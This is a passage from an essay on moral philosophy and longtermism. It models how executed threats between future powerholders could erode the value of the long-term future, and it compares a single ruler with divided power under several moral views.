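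The value of w depends on ethics and technology. On some moral views, suffering matters more than equally intense happiness. Even if the two matter equally, extreme suffering might take fewer resources to produce than equally extreme happiness.

Threateners would also tend to choose harms with a high w. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect Alice to get more leverage by threatening to cause harm than by threatening to destroy or withhold something good, if both require the same sacrifice from her. This makes the danger worse, because creating suffering can push the value of the future below zero, which destroying good things cannot do.

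However, Alice chooses the harm that matters most to Bob, and Bob's values may be mistaken. If he worships a statue and she fills a galaxy with defaced copies of it, the real loss may be only the wasted galaxy, in which case w is zero. Surrogate goals would have a similar effect by drawing threats towards something harmless.

No one appears to have published an estimate of s or w for threats of this kind. Moorhouse and MacAskill's companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, puts the worst achievable future at −1 on some moral views and −10,000 on another, but only to illustrate how to compare views under uncertainty.

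In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value. He is comfortable saying that it will be above 1 per cent, at least leaving aside s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. He warns that unprevented threats could make the future worse than nothing.

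If his guess is right, the table understates how much threats matter, because it assumes that every other resource does as much good as possible. If those resources achieve only a tenth of that, then with s at 1 per cent and w at 9, the good comes to 0.099 and the harm to 0.09. Threats then wipe out about 91 per cent of the value instead of 10 per cent.

### Why the moral view matters

The formula treats value as proportional to resources, so two flourishing galaxies are worth twice as much as one. This view is unbounded, because more good always adds value. A view that is bounded above limits how good the future can be, so further good adds almost nothing once a civilisation is near the limit.

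A bounded view can combine good and bad in two ways. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling to what is left. Separate aggregation applies the ceiling to the good alone, values the bad on its own scale, and then adds the results.

*No Easy Eutopia* gives an example in which joint and separate aggregation lead to very different results. A pleasant society around a single star is already halfway to the ceiling on value, and an equal amount of bad is halfway to an equally distant floor. Civilisation then spreads to 10 billion trillion stars, all but one of them good. The one bad star hardly matters under joint aggregation. Under separate aggregation, however, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.5 or worse, so the future achieves at most about half of its possible value.

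If 1 per cent of resources were used to carry out threats, the resulting bad would fill 100 million trillion star systems. Under separate aggregation, the value of the good would then be near its upper limit and the value of the bad near its lower limit, so the total would be about zero. Under joint aggregation, the future's value would still be close to its upper limit, as long as good and bad were weighted equally.

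Under joint aggregation, a smaller share of bads can cancel out the goods if bads weigh more. With w at 99 and s at 0.9 per cent, the good still exceeds the bad by a tenth of all resources, enough to keep the future's value near the ceiling. At 1 per cent they cancel out, and at 1.1 per cent the bad exceeds the good by about a tenth. A tiny change in s turns a nearly ideal future into a terrible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this "scale tipping" as a reason to doubt joint aggregation.

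They call a future mostly great if it achieves more than half of the possible value. If executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources, they reach these conclusions:

| The correct moral view | Prospects |
|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint, bads not much heavier than goods | Mostly great future likely |
| Bounded above, joint, bads much heavier | Mostly great future unlikely |
| Bounded above, separate, with a floor at least as far from zero as the ceiling | Zero at best |
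| Bounded above, separate, with no floor or a very distant one | Probably worse than extinction |
| Unbounded, bads not much heavier | Uncertain |
| Unbounded, bads much heavier | Mostly great future unlikely |

The uncertainty about unbounded views comes mostly from problems other than threats. On those views, a mostly great future requires people to use most of the resources within reach for a very specific purpose, and groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose have little to trade.

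Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation the more natural of the two, and they doubt there is any limit to how bad a future can be. If they are right, the future's value is extremely sensitive to threats, but it is just as sensitive to every other kind of harm. If one bad star in 10 billion trillion is too many, then ordinary cruelty and accidents would probably rule out a mostly great future even if nobody made a threat. Preventing threats from being carried out by mistake would still make the future less bad, but it could not make it mostly great.

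### Would one ruler be safer?

If threats between rivals are so dangerous, it may seem better for one actor to hold all the power, since it would have no rival to threaten. Whether this follows depends on what each arrangement would otherwise achieve. Let c be the share of attainable value that a world under one ruler would achieve, and m the share that a divided world would achieve without threats. The divided world is better if

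m(1 − s) − ws > c,

which means that s has to be below (m − c)/(m + w). If c is higher than m, the single ruler is better even without any threats.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* offers a simple model of how c and m might differ. A few people, called bodhisattvas, want to use as much of the universe as possible for the right ends. About as many rivals want the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else cares mainly about the Milky Way and its neighbours and would give up the distant galaxies for little in return. The bodhisattvas and rivals therefore divide those galaxies, and the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share.

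Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival. A ruler picked at random has a 0.01 per cent chance of being a bodhisattva, so c is 0.0001. If 10,000 people picked at random share power, there is an 86 per cent chance that they include at least one bodhisattva or rival. In those cases, bodhisattvas get half of the distant galaxies on average, so m is about 0.43.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that is less favourable to a divided world. If 1 person in 1,000 has suitable altruistic values, these people would hold about 1 per cent of the resources belonging to people whose wants grow in proportion to their wealth. If the future's value comes only from that share, m is 0.01. If a random ruler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing those values, and a ruler without them would achieve nothing of value, c is 0.001. The table shows how large s could be before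 one ruler became the better choice.

| Assumptions | w = 1 | w = 9 | w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.43, c = 0.0001 | 30% | 4.6% | 0.43% |
| m = 0.01, c = 0.001 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |

In the top row, threats would have to be very common or very harmful to justify concentrating power, while in the bottom row a fairly small share could be enough. All these inputs are guesses. Forethought's own range for how common bodhisattvas are runs from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million.

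### What a single ruler might do

Some people expect a single ruler to do much better than these models assume. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and then pursuing it. If the ruler had excellent AI advisers and plenty of wealth, c might be close to m, and even a small risk from threats would then be enough to favour a single ruler.

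They doubt this would happen. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that a ruler would avoid learning them or not want to act on them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions, so the ruler's conclusions would probably satisfy only the ruler. *The value of moral diversity* adds that a dictator may hear only from people and AI systems that depend on the dictator's favour. Forethought expects most of the benefit of arguing with equals to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred.

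Concentrated power also blocks beneficial trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view, and if nobody in power holds that view, its supporters have nothing to bargain with.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a gain that only many people acting together can achieve. In its example, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Once their basic needs are met, each can spend money on simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or on flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each person values a dollar's worth of copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of civilisations, so neither a lone ruler nor people acting separately would spend anything on civilisations.

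But if all 10 billion people agree to give a dollar each, every dollar a person gives brings $10 billion of spending on civilisations. The giver values that spending twice as much as a dollar's worth of copies, so together they spend $99 trillion on civilisations.

How much goes to the common good depends on what people want. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for private use and no more. A ruler with 2 million units keeps one and spends the rest on the common good. If a million people share the same 2 million units and care very little about the common good, they keep half and spend the other half on it. People who can't coordinate may also spend less on the common good than a ruler would, because it takes fewer resources to satisfy one person's private wants than many people's. Coordinating is hard, since everyone would rather let others contribute. Forethought doubts that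 voluntary contracts would solve this, and favours widely shared power under a government that can levy taxes.

Coordination could also make threats more effective, because a group united around one shared value is easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. Forethought thinks the group would probably still be better off by its own standards, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

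### When more powerholders mean more danger

*The value of moral diversity* also considers destroyers, powerholders who might wipe out everything. A destroyer might try to extort concessions from the others by threatening to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy the universe. If 1 person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance. In this version of the model, adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm after that.

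Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that a single actor could do so much damage, and puts the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future at 10,000 to a million. It suspects the true best number is higher, because the models leave out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness.

The model leaves out mistaken threats between ordinary powerholders and gives a ruined world a value of zero rather than a negative value. Both choices make a divided world look better. But the model assumes that a single ruler does no harm, which makes concentrated power look better.

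A ruler without rivals can still cause suffering, for instance by creating digital servants with miserable lives. It would also police its subjects and sometimes punish innocent ones. If a ruler spent 1 per cent of resources harmfully, and w was 99, c would be about −0.99 instead of 0.0001. The largest tolerable s for the divided world in the top row of the last table would then rise from 0.43 to 1.43 per cent. A high w alone therefore doesn't favour a single ruler, because for people who give great weight to suffering, the comparison is mostly about which world would spend more on harm.

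Dividing power among a few powerholders may be worse than either giving it all to one ruler or dividing it among many. In the bodhisattva model, two randomly chosen powerholders achieve an average of only 0.0002, because they probably include no bodhisattva. That is hardly better than one ruler achieves, and the two can threaten each other. If w is 1, executed threats that take up more than 0.01 per cent of resources would cancel the advantage over one ruler.

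Establishing a single ruler may itself involve threats and fighting. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all contest. A concentration of power may also be hard to undo. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists it among the events that could have extremely lasting effects. A divided world that suffered too many mistaken threats could still try to centralise later, if it survived them.

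A divided world could also let people pursue different values while enforcing common rules against threats. With m at 0.43, w at 9 and s at 1 per cent, threats would reduce the future's value by about 0.09, so preventing them would be worth giving up as much as a fifth of what the divided world would otherwise achieve. *The value of moral diversity* suggests one such rule, under which powerholders could leave the solar system only after making verifiable commitments not to destroy everything.

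Rules against threats in general would be harder to write. Existing laws ban blackmail and threats of violence, but Moorhouse and MacAskill note that these laws allow some threats that destroy value. Creating something that another group finds abhorrent may be legal, and a court may struggle to tell whether someone is creating it as a threat or because they want it.
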